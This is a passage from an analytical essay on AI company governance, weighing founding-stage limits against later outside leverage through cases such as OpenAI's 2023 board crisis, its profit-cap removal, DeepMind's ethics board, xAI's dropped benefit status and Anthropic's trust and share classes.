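National constitutions raise the same problem on a larger scale. In *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process*, the political theorist Jon Elster (1995) examined constitutions written in Europe and North America since the 1780s and found that almost all followed a crisis, such as a revolution, a defeat in war or the collapse of a regime. Sweden's 1974 constitution was a rare exception. Elster argued that people settle their differences only when delay hurts them. Canada after 1982 and Poland after 1992 both tried to reform their constitutions without an urgent reason, and both efforts stalled.

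Elster's evidence shows that new limits usually follow crises, but he started from constitutions that exist, so it does not show that most crises produce new limits.

Elster was also uneasy about his own finding. People who write rules for future generations should be calm and impartial, but a crisis brings fear, anger and bargaining by threat. In 1789, French deputies debated under threat from both royal troops and Paris crowds, and many voted against their convictions out of fear. Elster suggested that a legislature should not write the constitution it will live under, that drafters should have a time limit so nobody can win by stalling, and that the text should take effect some time after its adoption. By the same reasoning, the board of an AI company should not draft the terms on which outsiders will supervise it. Elster conceded that a crisis rarely leaves time for a delayed start.

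In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon argued that governments act when a recognised problem, a workable proposal and favourable politics come together. He called these short periods policy windows. Some open on a schedule, for example when a law comes up for renewal, and others open after a disaster. Specialists usually develop the proposals for years while they wait for a window. Reformers can therefore write a limit in calm conditions and get it adopted in a crisis. For companies, the windows that outsiders can predict are funding rounds and listings.

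Hall's main example, the English settlement of 1688–89, is also the best-known case of a limit on power that came out of conflict and lasted. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) traces the settlement to the Crown's need for money. In 1617 the Crown received £450,000 and spent £486,000. Parliament offered taxes in exchange for limits on royal power, but the kings preferred to sell land and monopolies and to force their subjects to lend them money. In the 1630s, higher customs duties almost let Charles I govern without Parliament.

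Parliament won its first large concessions in the early 1640s, when it abolished the Star Chamber, a royal court that could reverse judgments against the king. These concessions did not give it lasting security. After the monarchy returned in 1660, the Crown turned to a new method, rewriting the charters of the towns that elected members of Parliament. In the mid-1680s, the rechartered towns elected 104 members, only one of whom belonged to the Whigs, the main opposition.

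North and Weingast argued that the later settlement held because both sides had reasons to keep it. Parliament had helped remove two kings, so its threat to remove another was credible. In return for a veto over taxes and loans, Parliament gave the Crown a reliable income, which let the new king, William III, fight a major war against France. Government borrowing grew more than tenfold between 1688 and 1697, a sign that lenders expected repayment.

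Outsiders who want a lasting limit need to control something that insiders need every year. A supplier of computing power, or a regulator who renews a licence, can refuse next time, while an investor who pays once has little left to withhold. This leverage weakens when insiders find an alternative. North and Weingast noted that Edward I of England confiscated the wealth of his Jewish lenders once Italian merchants could lend to him on a larger scale.

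Historians dispute how much changed in 1688. *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* (2012), by Gary Cox, reports critics' objections that the most important reforms came gradually before the revolution and that interest rates on public debt did not fall sharply after it. Cox credits the revolution with a different set of constitutional reforms. If the critics are right, outsiders gained power gradually instead of all at once, which still counts against the idea that limits have to be set at the start.

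North and Weingast also thought that Parliament's side would probably have lost if the English Crown had possessed a standing army, as the French and Spanish crowns did. This condition may matter more for AI. Hall in effect warns in Free Systems that an AI company with a decisive lead would have the equivalent of a standing army.

### Investors may want fewer limits

In a funding round, investors hold the veto and use it for themselves. The reforms at Uber gave shareholders power in proportion to their stakes, and SoftBank received two board seats. Drivers, passengers and cities received no seats. According to jeanne-s, SoftBank later used its money to push for weaker rules, pressing OpenAI to remove the caps on its investors' returns.

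Investors and the public sometimes want the same thing. Uber's investors turned against Kalanick when his conduct threatened the value of their shares. But investors will rarely support a limit that costs them money, such as a slower release or a cap on profit. A funding round is therefore a good time to take power away from a reckless founder. Outsiders who want a rule that reduces returns need a regulatory review, because the official who can refuse approval has no share in the profits.

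Taking power from a founder also doesn't give it to the public. If the founder cares more about safety than the other shareholders do, switching to one vote per share makes the company less safe. Advocates of later leverage have no general answer to this, so they have to judge for each company whether the likely replacements would be better than the current insiders.

### Attention fades

Kingdon observed that policy windows close quickly. People decide they have dealt with the problem, officials change jobs, or another event takes over the news. Insiders who expect this can make promises in a crisis and abandon them afterwards. If Benchmark's account is right, Kalanick abandoned his promises within weeks of signing his letter.

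The usual advice is to demand a change in who can block decisions and to write it into the charter while the pressure lasts. Kalanick's letter relied on his continued cooperation, but once Uber's new charter took effect, he would have needed the board and a majority of the votes to regain his extra votes.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much a limit's durability matters. Suppose a company passes through five later moments. At each one, outsiders have a 20% chance of winning a limit if none exists, and insiders have some chance of removing an existing one.

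| Insiders' chance of removing the limit at each moment | Chance it is in force after five moments, if adopted at founding | Chance it is in force after five moments, if not |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 85% | 61% |
| 20% | 54% | 46% |

Having the limit from the start helps in both cases, but the advantage shrinks from 24 points to 8 when insiders can easily remove the limit. The strongest argument against relying on founding rules is that an early rule insiders can repeal adds little after a few rounds, and outsiders will have to win it again anyway. By the same calculation, later victories are also worth much less if insiders can easily reverse them. The calculation assumes that outsiders' chances stay at 20%, which is probably too high if the company keeps growing more powerful.

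### Rules made in a panic

Even a rule that lasts may be bad. The standard example is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed in July 2002 after accounting frauds at the energy company Enron and the telecommunications company WorldCom. The act required fully independent audit committees, barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audited, and banned most company loans to executives.

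Roberta Romano of Yale Law School criticized these provisions in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005). She reviewed the research and found little evidence that such measures improved audits or company performance. Congress had adopted them with little debate, in an election year and a falling market. Reformers had promoted many of them for years before the frauds. She recommended making them optional, and later argued that laws passed in a financial crisis should expire unless Congress renews them.

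John Coffee of Columbia Law School answered Romano and other critics in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012), named after the law that followed the 2008 financial crisis. He argued that ordinary investors are many and scattered, and each has too little at stake to lobby, while banks and company managers are few and well organised, so they usually get their way. A crisis is the rare time when politicians gain by helping investors, and an imperfect law passed then may be the only one they can get. Afterwards, enforcement weakens as the industry lobbies for exemptions. Coffee opposed making such laws expire automatically because the organised side would win the little-noticed vote on renewal.

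Romano and Coffee largely agree about how crisis laws come about, but they disagree about whether it is worse for a bad rule to stay or a good rule to lapse. For AI companies, the answer depends partly on what the rule does. As with founding rules, the risk from a bad rule that stays is greatest for detailed requirements, such as who may sit on a committee. The risk is smaller for a power to inspect a company or delay a release, because an outside body can decline to use that power.

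Kingdon's account also weakens Romano's complaint about old proposals. Congress could not have drafted much new law in the weeks after WorldCom collapsed, so it adopted proposals that already existed. If those proposals had little evidence behind them, the remedy is to test better ones in advance. Regulators and researchers could try inspections or release delays with companies that volunteer, and would then have evidence when a crisis makes other companies willing to listen.

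## Do structures set early hold when insiders resist them?

The fullest test of founding rules so far came at OpenAI in November 2023. The charity's board used a power the founders had given it in 2019 to dismiss the chief executive, but agreed within four days to reinstate him.

### What OpenAI's founders promised

Sam Altman's early plan for OpenAI required the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. He described the plan to Elon Musk in a November 2015 email, which OpenAI (2024) later published. The bylaws would contain the rule, and the researchers' employment contracts would refer to it. Altman, Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever would sit on the board and elect two outsiders, so insiders would have held three of the five seats and chosen who filled the others.

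OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, dated 8 December 2015 and included in its California charity registration (OpenAI 2017), creates a corporation without stock. Three days later OpenAI (2015) announced a non-profit that would try to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". A non-profit's directors owe their duties to its charitable purposes. Normally only the directors and the state attorney general can sue to enforce those duties, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review. The founders gave up almost nothing in 2015 by choosing this legal form, and it gave a public official lasting power over the company.

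Other founding promises were weaker. The certificate committed OpenAI to seek to open-source its technology "when applicable". In its filings for 2016 and 2017, which Fortune (2026) compared with later ones, OpenAI wrote that it wanted to share its plans and capabilities openly. By 2018 it was warning that safety and security concerns would reduce what it published.

The first fight over control of OpenAI came in 2017. The founders had concluded that they would need billions of dollars to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Musk, the main donor, agreed that the next step was a for-profit company. He wanted to be chief executive and own 50% to 60% of the shares. On 13 September he proposed that investors in a round he would dominate should appoint four directors and the common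 shareholders three. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but this would change quickly as the board grew to perhaps 16 and his share of the seats fell to a quarter.

Musk's own terms made that dilution doubtful. Adding a director would have required the agreement of all but one of the existing directors, so any two could have blocked it. Musk would have appointed four of the seven directors, so he could have kept the board at seven indefinitely.

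Greg Brockman and Sutskever, both co-founders, sent their objections a week later. They feared that Musk would keep absolute control as the company approached AGI, whatever he intended at the time. Musk had told them that their greatest power was their ability to leave. They disagreed because they thought a company close to AGI would matter more than any individual. They also admitted that they had not pressed him on control because of the prospect of a financial return in two or three years, and that they "thought that our equity is good enough". Musk replied nine minutes later that discussions were over and that he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to stay. He left the board in February 2018.

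This gives some support to advocates of founding rules, because people with little yet to lose refused to hand one man control of the company and gave up a large source of money to do so. But the co-founders' refusal to sign stopped Musk, not a rule, and their own attachment to the charity was weakening. In journal entries from November 2017, published in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp", meaning a for-profit company with a social purpose, and that he could not honestly say they were committed to the non-profit. OpenAI published these papers to answer Musk's lawsuit, so the selection favours its side, although Musk's lawyers had quoted the same journal against it. A jury rejected the lawsuit in May 2026 because Musk had sued too late, as Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit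 mission* (2026) reported.

In April 2018 OpenAI published the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles separate from its certificate of incorporation. OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI did not say who would judge whether a rival qualified.

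The for-profit business followed in March 2019. OpenAI (2019) described a partnership that could pay returns to investors and employees but remained under the control of the charity's board. The first investors could earn at most 100 times their money, and everything beyond the caps would go to the charity. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake at one time, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests conflicted with the mission. Staff and investors signed papers, with the warning in a large purple box, accepting that the mission came first even if they lost their stakes. *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development* (Frazier, 2025) quotes the operating agreement, which placed the mission and the OpenAI Charter above any obligation to make a profit.

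OpenAI therefore met the requirements of the theory of founding rules. People without a financial stake held the power to refuse, and the investors had consented in writing before they paid.

### November 2023, day by day

The board had eight directors in March 2019, five of whom did not work for OpenAI. By November 2023 it had six, and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever still held three of the seats. The others belonged to Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who had joined the board in 2018, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). The three outsiders needed a fourth vote to dismiss Altman, and it had to come from an insider.

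Testimony in Musk's lawsuit has since added detail on how they got it. Toner said the decision began when Sutskever confided his concerns to her, and that the directors saw "a pattern of behavior" with no single cause, Newsday reported. Sutskever testified that he had spent a year gathering evidence of what he considered Altman's dishonesty, which he put in a 52-page document. He had also long discussed removing Altman with Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Murati testified that Altman would say one thing to one person and the opposite to another, and that he was "creating chaos", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Altman spoke of misunderstandings and denied trying to deceive the board, according to ABC7 News'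 *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026).

On Friday 17 November the board announced that it had dismissed Altman because he had not been "consistently candid" with it. It made Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company that evening. Microsoft, which had invested $10 billion earlier in the year, had only a few minutes' notice.

Over the weekend, investors and executives pressed the directors to reverse the decision. OpenAI had been arranging a sale of employees' shares to outside investors. The buyers began to withdraw, and some investors considered valuing their holdings at zero, according to the Harvard chapter. Altman went back to the office on Sunday to negotiate. At some point during those days he texted Murati to ask whether things were going in a good or bad direction, and she answered, "Sam this is very bad". Jurors saw the exchange,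 which Fortune (2026) reported. On Sunday night the board refused to reinstate him and appointed Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, as its second interim chief in three days. A few hours later Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at the company.

On Monday employees published a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated him. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them there were positions for everyone. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed. Sutskever signed too, and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal. The outside directors still had legal control, because Altman and Brockman were off the board and D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley could outvote Sutskever three to one.

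The board gave way late on Tuesday 21 November. Altman returned as chief executive, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed and was joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, as chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. The departing directors won agreement that Altman and Brockman would not sit on the new board at first and that an outside law firm would investigate. The firm, WilmerHale, finished in March 2024, and Altman rejoined the board at once, less than four months after the agreement.

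### Why a valid legal power failed

No court overturned the dismissal, and WilmerHale concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion. The directors still lost because other people could take away what the company needed.

The Harvard chapter explains this by extending the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales's idea of "amoral drift", the way companies shed their social commitments. In their account, the pressure comes from shareholders. When a bidder offers a good price for a company that it plans to run less scrupulously, even small shareholders who dislike the plan sell, because each knows that one vote will not decide the outcome. Boards that want to avoid a takeover therefore become less scrupulous first. The usual protections, such as special share classes or control by a charitable foundation, take power away from shareholders.

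OpenAI did that, but it paid its staff and its main supplier, Microsoft, with stakes in future profits. The chapter calls such parties "superstakeholders". They want profit as shareholders do, but they can also withdraw something scarce, such as employees' labour or Microsoft's computing power. Altman once told an interviewer that losing access to Microsoft's servers would effectively paralyse OpenAI's work.

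The employees' share sale finally closed in February 2024 at a price that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. Ignoring any dilution, shares worth $1 million at the earlier price would have sold for about $2.8 million. An employee who expected that payment in November 2023 had a strong financial reason to want the old chief executive back, regardless of what the letter said about the mission.

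Microsoft's offer to hire the staff mattered as much as the money, because it made holding out worse for the directors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they valued a company without Altman but with its staff at 10, and a company with Altman restored and a new board at 4. If the staff had resigned and scattered among rival laboratories, the directors might have valued the result at 5, since no one laboratory would have gained a decisive advantage, and they would have refused to reinstate him. If the staff moved together to Microsoft, they would carry on the same work with no charity overseeing them. The directors might have valued that at only 1, so they would have reinstated Altman and accepted a new board. The offer also made the threat to resign easier to believe, because no employee had to risk being the only one to leave.

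In a 2017 email, Brockman and Sutskever wrongly rejected Musk's claim that the ability to leave was their greatest power. Six years later, the staff defeated the board because they could leave together. But in the same email, Brockman and Sutskever accurately described the superstakeholder problem when they admitted that the equity they expected had made them less interested in who controlled the company.

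The chapter's account of the directors' reasoning is admittedly speculative, and the letter doesn't show why each of the 700 employees signed it. Some employees admired Altman, and others were angry that nobody would explain the decision. Sutskever held a stake that he estimated in 2026 at about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News, yet he had helped start the revolt against Altman. He told the court that OpenAI's mission "is larger than the structure". On that view, a director who cares about the mission may give up the structure to keep the company together.

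The chapter suggests ways to create fewer superstakeholders. A company could pay staff and suppliers in cash. It could raise that cash by selling bonds that it need not repay if it meets its social goals, or by issuing cheap debt that turns into shares if it abandons them. It could also tie employees' shares to its safety record. The chapter acknowledges that few investors want such bonds and that someone has to measure safety, possibly the same board that has drifted. Shares of this kind usually depend on results over three years, while some harms may take much longer to appear. Insiders are most willing to accept limits at the founding stage, but that is also when a company most needs to pay people in equity, and a young company short of cash would struggle to adopt either method.

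### Whether the board simply handled it badly

Altman, Nadella and WilmerHale all criticised how the directors dismissed Altman. According to WilmerHale, the board acted on a shortened timetable, gave key stakeholders no advance notice, and neither made a full inquiry nor let Altman respond. Nadella testified that the dismissal was "amateur city" and that he never got clarity about the alleged lack of candour, according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*. Although the directors had a 52-page document, they gave the public only a one-phrase explanation. A fuller explanation that Friday might have kept some of the staff neutral.

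The investors who forced out Uber's founder in 2017 did better than OpenAI's directors because they had agreed among themselves before they confronted him. OpenAI's directors had lined up no allies, and the successor they chose soon sided against them.

This criticism is fair, but better handling could have achieved only so much. Advance notice to Microsoft or the staff would also have given Altman time to organise. A good explanation would not have restored the share sale if the buyers thought the company was worth much less without him. Uber's investors had to persuade people who owned shares and expected them to gain value when the founder left, whereas the people with shares in OpenAI expected them to lose value. Because the charity had no shareholders, its board was free from investors but also had no allies to rally.

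The directors may have been wrong about Altman. WilmerHale found that a breakdown in trust had prompted their decision to remove him and that his conduct did not require it. Stokel-Walker (2026) notes in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power* that people still dispute what happened. If the directors were wrong, the staff revolt saved OpenAI from a mistake. But the staff signed their letter without seeing the evidence, so the same threat would probably have worked against a board that was right.

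The evidence is mixed. Poor preparation probably explains why OpenAI's board lost within days in 2023 and with so few concessions, and the superstakeholder argument explains why it had so little room for error. European experience suggests that charities can control companies for longer than OpenAI's did. According to the Harvard chapter, foundation-owned firms in Europe are fairly profitable, and they do best when the foundation's directors keep some distance from the managers but still think of themselves as owners. At OpenAI, managers held half the board seats, and the outsiders in the other half seem to have known little about the mood of the staff.

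### Promises that lapsed without a fight

Most early promises at AI companies have ended more quietly. In April 2026, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out five principles for OpenAI, which did not include its 2018 pledge to stop competing with a safer project. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside, but OpenAI had not formally withdrawn the pledge, and the 2018 text was still on its website in June. Altman did write that OpenAI expected to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further, and he promised to be transparent about changes to its principles. But a rival laboratory would have no way to compel OpenAI to honour the 2018 pledge.

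A contract also failed to hold. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI licensed only its pre-AGI technology, and their agreements long provided that Microsoft's commercial rights would lapse once OpenAI achieved AGI. That clause appeared to end on 27 April 2026, according to Willison (2026), a software developer who traced its wording over the years. It had protected the public's interest in AGI, but only OpenAI and Microsoft were parties to it, so they could drop it whenever they both wanted to.

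When Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind in January 2014, DeepMind's founders made an ethics board a condition of the sale. Hal Hodson reported in the magazine *1843* in 2019 that a legal agreement placed any AGI that DeepMind created under the board's control. Neither company published the names of the board's members. The founders later negotiated with Google for a more independent legal structure for the whole laboratory, because they thought a single corporation should not control such powerful technology. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks after several years.

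DeepMind's founders had the most leverage in the weeks before they sold, when Google wanted the company but did not yet own it. After the sale, Google paid the salaries and supplied the computing power. The founders could still resign, but they no longer had shares in DeepMind to withhold, and no outside official could hold Google to the agreement. There is no public report of the ethics board overruling Google.

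xAI is the clearest case of a limit that cost nothing to drop. Musk registered it in Nevada in March 2023 as a benefit corporation. CNBC reported in August 2025 that the company had ended that status by May 2024, less than three months before Musk filed his federal lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission. xAI made no announcement, so the change escaped wide notice for about 15 months. It probably made little practical difference, since Musk controlled the company and, as the Harvard chapter reports, some scholars regard PBC status as nearly redundant anyway.

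Anthropic's case is harder to judge. In September 2023, two years after its founding, it adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy that committed it to pause developing more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. It rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause on its own if it lacked a significant lead over competitors. The company argued that the world could become less safe if a careful laboratory stopped while less careful ones continued.

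That argument has some force, and the conditional commitments that Hall proposed in Free Systems rest on similar reasoning. But under the new condition, the promise applies mainly when pausing would hurt Anthropic least. In the race model of Bova and colleagues, companies cut safety when the race is close. A promise to pause is most valuable in a close race, and Anthropic no longer makes one for that situation.

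Anthropic's trust did not prevent the policy change. The earlier policy allowed the board to amend it after consulting the trustees, who had no veto. According to the Harvard chapter, the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the directors by 2025 at the latest. Either the directors the trustees had chosen agreed with the change, or the trustees had not yet filled all the seats they could. The trustees may well have thought the change wise. If they were careless, though, hardly anyone could have challenged them, because Anthropic's lawyers say that only the company and sufficiently large groups of stockholders can sue to enforce the trust. Stockholders are unlikely, according to the chapter, to sue trustees for permitting something unsafe but profitable.

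### What separated the rules that held

Three things differ between these rules: who could change them, who would notice a change, and who could enforce them.

| Rule | Who could change it | Who would notice | Who could enforce it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity controls OpenAI's business (2019) | The charity's board, subject to two attorneys general | Officials, former staff, the press | The directors and the attorneys general | Survives in altered form |
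| OpenAI stops competing with a safer project (2018) | OpenAI | Anyone who compared the documents | The charity's board, at most | Missing from the 2026 principles |
| Microsoft loses its rights at AGI (2019) | OpenAI and Microsoft together | The press | OpenAI or Microsoft | Appeared to end in April 2026 |
| Ethics board for DeepMind (2014) | Google and DeepMind | Almost nobody | DeepMind's founders, against their employer | No known decision |
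| xAI's benefit status (2023) | Musk, through his control | Anyone who checked Nevada's records | Stockholders | Dropped by May 2024 |
| Anthropic pauses without safeguards (2023) | Anthropic's board | Anyone who compared versions | Nobody outside the company | Dropped in February 2026 |

In the table's cases, where the people bound by a rule could change it by themselves, they eventually did or stopped mentioning it. The table probably overstates how often early promises fail, because these cases are well known and a promise that a company quietly keeps rarely makes news. Still, the only rule to survive a serious attempt at removal was one that insiders couldn't remove without a public official's acquiescence. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware used their authority over the charity to keep it in control.

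Publicity alone did little. xAI's change went unnoticed for over a year and Anthropic's made headlines the same day, but neither company reversed course. Public attention matters when the people who notice a change can reach someone with the power to challenge it. The former employees and academics who opposed OpenAI's restructuring could not sue, but they could write to two officials who had that power.

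Frazier doubts that state attorneys general are a dependable safeguard. He argues that they lack the resources and political will to hold large companies to account, and that leaving the matter to individual states produces conflicting rules. He wants Congress to create a federal charter for the leading laboratories. He may be right about the long run, but OpenAI's staff cannot pressure an attorney general by threatening to quit, as they did the directors who dismissed Altman.

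The kind of power outsiders held also mattered. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors had to impose a change and then keep the company running while staff, investors and Microsoft resisted. Delay hurt the directors, and they gave way in four days. When OpenAI wanted to restructure, the insiders needed the change, so they were the ones hurt by delay. These are two events at one company, but they suggest that early rules hold better when outsiders need only withhold consent than when they must act and live with the consequences. Anthropic's trust has both kinds of power. It can replace directors, who could dismiss a chief executive, and it has a say over changes to its own rights. The second power is more likely to work under pressure, unless founders and employees combine their votes to override it.

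## Does raising money strengthen outside checks or loosen them?

Investors can use a funding round to add or remove limits on a company, and their choice depends largely on how much they would lose from each limit. OpenAI and Anthropic both raised very large sums while people without a financial stake held power over the board. Investors pressed OpenAI to drop its limit on profits, but they let Anthropic keep the trust that holds this power.

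### The price of OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI created its profit cap in 2019 because it needed investors. Donations could not pay for the computing power and staff it expected to need, and ordinary shares would have given investors an unlimited claim on the profits from a technology that the founders had promised would benefit humanity. As a compromise, OpenAI capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, so someone who put in $1 million could take out at most $100 million.

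Few investments return 100 times the money put in, so the cap cost the first investors very little. Later investors faced lower caps, because OpenAI had said it would reduce them as it made progress. In an invented example, an investor sees a 50% chance of losing everything, a 40% chance of doubling the money and a 10% chance of making 30 times as much. The expected return is 0.4 × 2 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.8 times the investment. A cap of 100 times doesn't change that, but a cap of 10 times lowers it to 1.8, so an investor who wants an expected return of at least 2 times would refuse.

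OpenAI could respond to this refusal by lowering its share price instead of lifting the cap. If it sold its shares 20% more cheaply, each dollar would buy 1.25 times as many, and the expected return would be 0.4 × 2.5 + 0.1 × 10 = 2. The discount would leave existing shareholders with a smaller part of the company, so staff and early backers had their own reason to want the cap gone.

In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. According to press reports at the time, the money would turn into debt unless the company converted to a more conventional for-profit form within two years. Under such a clause investors don't need to make threats later, because if nothing changed, OpenAI would owe them $6.6 billion that it meant to spend on computing. That December OpenAI announced plans to restructure and explained that investors at this scale needed conventional equity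 and fewer custom terms. In 2025 SoftBank threatened to cut its investment, with a deadline at the end of that year, which put another $10 billion at risk.

In October 2025, OpenAI became a public benefit corporation and replaced its capped stakes with ordinary stock. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept its power over the board and took a 26% stake, as Stokel-Walker reports. SoftBank announced in December that it had paid its investment in full. It had apparently cared much more about the limit on its returns than about who appointed the directors.

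The charity's 26% stake is a different kind of asset from its old claim to everything above the caps. The table again uses invented numbers. It sets everyone else's capped claims at a total of $1 trillion and leaves out any share the charity had below the caps.

| Total paid to all owners | Charity's share under the caps | Charity's share with a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | $0 | $0.13 trillion |
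| $1 trillion | $0 | $0.26 trillion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $0.52 trillion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

Under these assumptions, the charity is better off with the stake until the total passes about $1.35 trillion, and much worse off after that. The foundation also received a warrant for more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, which would recover part of the difference. Still, the caps mattered most if OpenAI became extremely valuable, which is also the case the Windfall Clause was meant to cover, and investors negotiated the removal of that protection.

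### How money strengthened Anthropic's trust

Anthropic never capped returns. Seven former OpenAI employees founded it as a public benefit corporation in February 2021, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025). Anthropic added its main outside check in 2023, when it amended its charter at the close of its Series C funding round to create Class T, a class of stock that only the Long-Term Benefit Trust can hold. Anthropic describes the trust as its own design, and there is no sign that the new investors asked for it.

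The power of Anthropic's trustees was to grow in stages until they could elect a majority of the board, by 2027 at the latest, or earlier if the company raised enough money. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a blog post based on a copy of the charter from the State of Delaware, reports that the milestone was $6 billion in total funds raised. The post put Anthropic's total at $13.7 billion by November 2024. The trust had the right to elect a majority by 2025, so raising money early brought outside control forward by about two years.

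Tying a founding rule to a fundraising milestone is clever. A laboratory that raises more can build more powerful systems, so the amount it raises is a rough measure of how much the public has at stake. The founders also agreed to the milestone before they knew how quickly they would reach it.

One reason for investors to tolerate the arrangement was that directors elected by the trustees must weigh stockholders' interests alongside the public purpose, whereas the directors of OpenAI's charity had no duty to increase profits. This difference mattered to investors after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023. In TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, recalls that investors and clients kept asking him that weekend whether the same could happen at Anthropic, and that he told them it could not.

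Stockholders could also amend the trust by supermajority, a failsafe that, according to Morley and colleagues, "safeguards the interests of stockholders". The required supermajority would grow as the technology became more powerful. Fortune (2026) described the power to amend as a kill switch in investors' hands.

Anthropic's valuation rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $350 billion that November, and by June 2026 the company had raised a total of $141.1 billion. This weakens OpenAI's explanation that investors need a conventional structure to invest on this scale. They evidently need conventional returns, but they will pay a great deal for shares in a company whose board they don't control. A sceptic could reply that Anthropic's trustees have never publicly defied the founders or cost investors money, so nobody knows how investors would react if they did.

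### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to regulators on 1 June 2026. In September, Reuters and other outlets reported that the founders would receive special voting rights. The company published its prospectus, known as an S-1, on 26 October and listed on 19 November. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of common stock.

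| Class | Main holders | General votes | Claim on profits | Other rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share | Yes | None |
| N | Strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires them | Yes | Generally becomes Class A on sale to an unaffiliated buyer |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | No | Elects and removes a majority of directors |
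| F | Founder LLC, a company whose members are the seven founders | 50.1% of the total | No | None beyond its votes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | None | No | Votes on certain limited matters |

Class F is a single share whose number of votes adjusts to keep the founders at 50.1% of the vote. If the other shareholders have 10 billion votes, the founders' share carries about 10.04 billion. If the company then sells another 2 billion voting shares, the founders' share carries about 12.05 billion. Raising money this way therefore dilutes only the other shareholders' voting power.

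Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use the share, so Dario Amodei, the chief executive, cannot use the 50.1% by himself. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that a majority normally decides, so four founders can direct it. Some decisions need a larger majority. Libnanews' *Anthropic* says that if the founders cannot agree, the share's votes generally follow how the Class A holders voted.

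The founders also own ordinary Class A shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists between 241 million and 246 million for each founder, including some options, or about 1.7 billion in total. If they held a tenth of the Class A votes, those would add five percentage points to their 50.1%.

Class N shares limit the large technology companies most. Amazon owns nearly 15% of Anthropic's outstanding shares and Google about 13%, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*. If both hold Class N, as thezvi reports, the owners of more than a quarter of the company would have almost no votes until they sell.

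Google, Amazon and Microsoft also have influence over Anthropic in other ways. Anthropic has committed to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud services, $110 billion on Amazon's and $31 billion on Microsoft's, whether or not it uses them. All three companies also compete with it. Weiss describes how one supplier can paralyse a startup. That danger is smaller with three suppliers, but share classes alone don't remove it.

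### Who chooses the directors

The trustees appoint and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors, and the founders' votes decide the other three, so public shareholders cannot elect a director without the founders' support. The founders can keep both Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, on the board even if other shareholders object.

The trust's four seats give it a majority of only one. In his reading of the S-1, thezvi calls one of those seats "trickier" than the others. If conditions on that seat ever kept the trustees from filling it freely, they would be sure of choosing only three directors, the same number as the founders.

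The trust can dismiss the chief executive only through the directors it elects, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, and it does not set strategy. Kevin Frazier, the law scholar who wanted a federal charter for AI laboratories, told Stokel-Walker that he saw no explicit requirement in the prospectus that the board decide whether to release a dangerous model. The founders helped pick the first trustees, and Frazier called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

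The trust is an outside check on Anthropic's founders, but it has also let the company avoid a Nasdaq rule that would have kept one of them off a board committee. Nasdaq treats a company as "controlled" when a single holder elects most of its directors, and it exempts such companies from some of its rules on independence. Anthropic qualifies because of the trust, and KSL reported that it has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, a co-founder, on the committee that handles nominations and corporate governance.

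### Who can overrule the trust

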